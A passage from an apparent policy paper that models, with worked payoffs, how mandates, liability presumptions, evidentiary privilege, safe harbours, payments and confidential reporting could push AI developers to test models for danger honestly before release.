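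Outside research can also give a developer a reason to test. Suppose an outsider's finding comes too late to prevent the harm, but raises victims' chance of recovering damages from 0.05 to 0.8. The developer does better to test before release if it thinks the chance of such a finding is above 27 per cent. The same risk of liability gives a developer that does not want to test a reason to refuse the safe harbour, which is voluntary. Outsiders also often lack the access to a model's inner workings that a rigorous evaluation needs.

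### Five instruments compared

The table uses the figures for an AI developer, which earns 19.5 by selling untested and 17.5 by testing honestly.

| Instrument | Does it make not testing costly? | Does it remove the penalty for a bad result? | Who learns the result? | What must the state be able to judge? | What happens without a standard test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Yes, if the expected penalty is above 2 | No | The regulator | Whether an evaluation is good enough | Developers can comply with poor evaluations |
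| Presumption against untested models | Yes, if victims then recover more than 25% of the time | No | Victims who sue | Little in advance, but courts must judge adequacy later | Developers cannot know how much testing is enough |
| Privilege | No | Only in court | The regulator, if the law requires a report | Very little | It protects good and poor evaluations alike |
| Safe harbour | Only if victims would otherwise often recover | Yes, for developers that qualify | The certifier | Whether certifiers are competent and independent | A weak standard can become the norm |
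| Payment for data | Yes, if the payment is above 2 | No | Whoever pays, and the public if the terms require it | Whether the data are worth the money | Developers can collect payment for poor evaluations |

A mandate is the only one of the five that can reliably give a regulator information before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for one in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers and the government to block or reverse unsafe releases. But even a mandate fails unless the expected penalty for a superficial evaluation is above 1.5.

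A presumption can put more pressure on developers without requiring a large agency. If it raised the chance of recovery to 0.8, selling an untested model would earn only 12. But Wagner designed her presumption to fill a gap in the proof of causation. With AI, it may be clear from logs what the model did, and the dispute may be about whether the developer was careless. A presumption of negligence might then help victims more. Mukherjee and Chang make a related proposal, that courts use a system's safety architecture to judge whether its makers took enough care. Either approach deters only developers that can pay damages. In the example, a presumption makes testing worthwhile only if the developer has at least 31 available for damages.

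A privilege has no effect in the example because safeguards after a bad result cost the developer 5, the same as the damages it would expect to pay if it kept the result secret and sold without them. If safeguards cost 8 instead, a complete privilege would raise the expected earnings from testing from 17.2 to 17.5, but only because the developer would leave the safeguards out.

Safe harbours appeal to developers because they make the law predictable. A developer that knows which tests will protect it can plan and pay for them. A demanding standard could also make good practice more common. But the standard may stop improving, because a developer that already has its certificate gains little from using a better test until the certifier asks for one.

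Payment works somewhat better for AI than for chemicals, because the reward can stay just above 2 however strongly the developer suspects a problem. This holds only if safeguards cost no more than 5. Rivals would have little reason to buy the results, and public money might do more good if spent on better test methods.

The example can mislead because it treats testing as a yes-or-no choice. Large developers already test, and the harder question is how thoroughly. Suppose one test costs 1 and finds half of all dangerous models, while another costs 2 and finds them all, though no real evaluation is that reliable. The developer earns 18.5 with the cheaper test and 17.5 with the better one, but society gains 13.75 with the cheaper test and 17.5 with the better one. If a rule depends only on whether a developer evaluated its model, the developer will usually choose the cheaper test.

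### Required evaluation with limited use in lawsuits

Lawmakers could require evaluation, have developers report the results to a regulator in confidence, and bar the use of those results in private lawsuits. The bar matters when safeguards are imperfect. Suppose safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the harm from a dangerous model, reducing it from 100 to 10. The table shows what a bad result costs the developer, assuming a 20 per cent chance that a hidden result comes out.

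| What the developer does after a bad result | Safeguards | Expected damages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports it, and victims can use it | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Reports it, and victims cannot use it | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Hides it but adds safeguards | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Hides it and adds no safeguards | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If victims can use the report, the developer's best choice is to add safeguards without telling the regulator. The fine for hiding a result would have to exceed 30 to change that, and the maximum European fine in the earlier example was 1.8. If victims cannot use the report, reporting is the developer's best choice even without a fine.

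Encouraging this honesty would reduce victims' compensation. When a model with safeguards still injures people, they would recover an average of 0.5 out of losses of 10, instead of 8. A compensation fund could make up the difference if developers paid 0.75 into it for every model they released. Each developer would owe the same amount whatever its tests showed, so the charge would not discourage reporting. The fund would need access to the test results to judge claims. The regulator would also have to require good safeguards, because developers would save little in damages by improving them.

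A more serious objection is that the regulator might do nothing with the reports. EPA learned of DuPont's most important findings about PFOA from a lawyer who was suing the company. The law could reduce this risk by removing protection from a developer that concealed or falsified a result, and by leaving victims free to use chat logs, incident records and outsiders' findings. But if the developer reported honestly and the regulator ignored the report, victims would still lack some of their best evidence.

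Publishing some of the information would let outsiders notice when a regulator is inactive. Under Illinois's SB 315, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full audit reports, and developers must publish summaries. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal goes further, in that outside evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review stating whether they disagreed with its main claims.

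A published review might also help a victim's expert repeat the test. Repeating it could take far less time than a two-year rat study, if the developer had kept the model and a court ordered access to it. Limiting the use of official results would then hurt victims less than in a chemical case, but it would also protect developers less.

None of this deals with a developer that runs a superficial evaluation, because that developer has no bad result to report. It earns 19, while a developer that evaluates honestly earns 16.7 if victims can use the results and 17.45 if they cannot. Preventing victims from using the results therefore lowers the expected penalty needed to deter superficial evaluations from 2.3 to about 1.6, but the regulator still has to recognise them.

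Outside researchers could help with this, although they can begin only after release. If they had more than about a 21 per cent chance of proving a danger that the developer had missed, honest evaluation would be in the developer's interest even without a fine.
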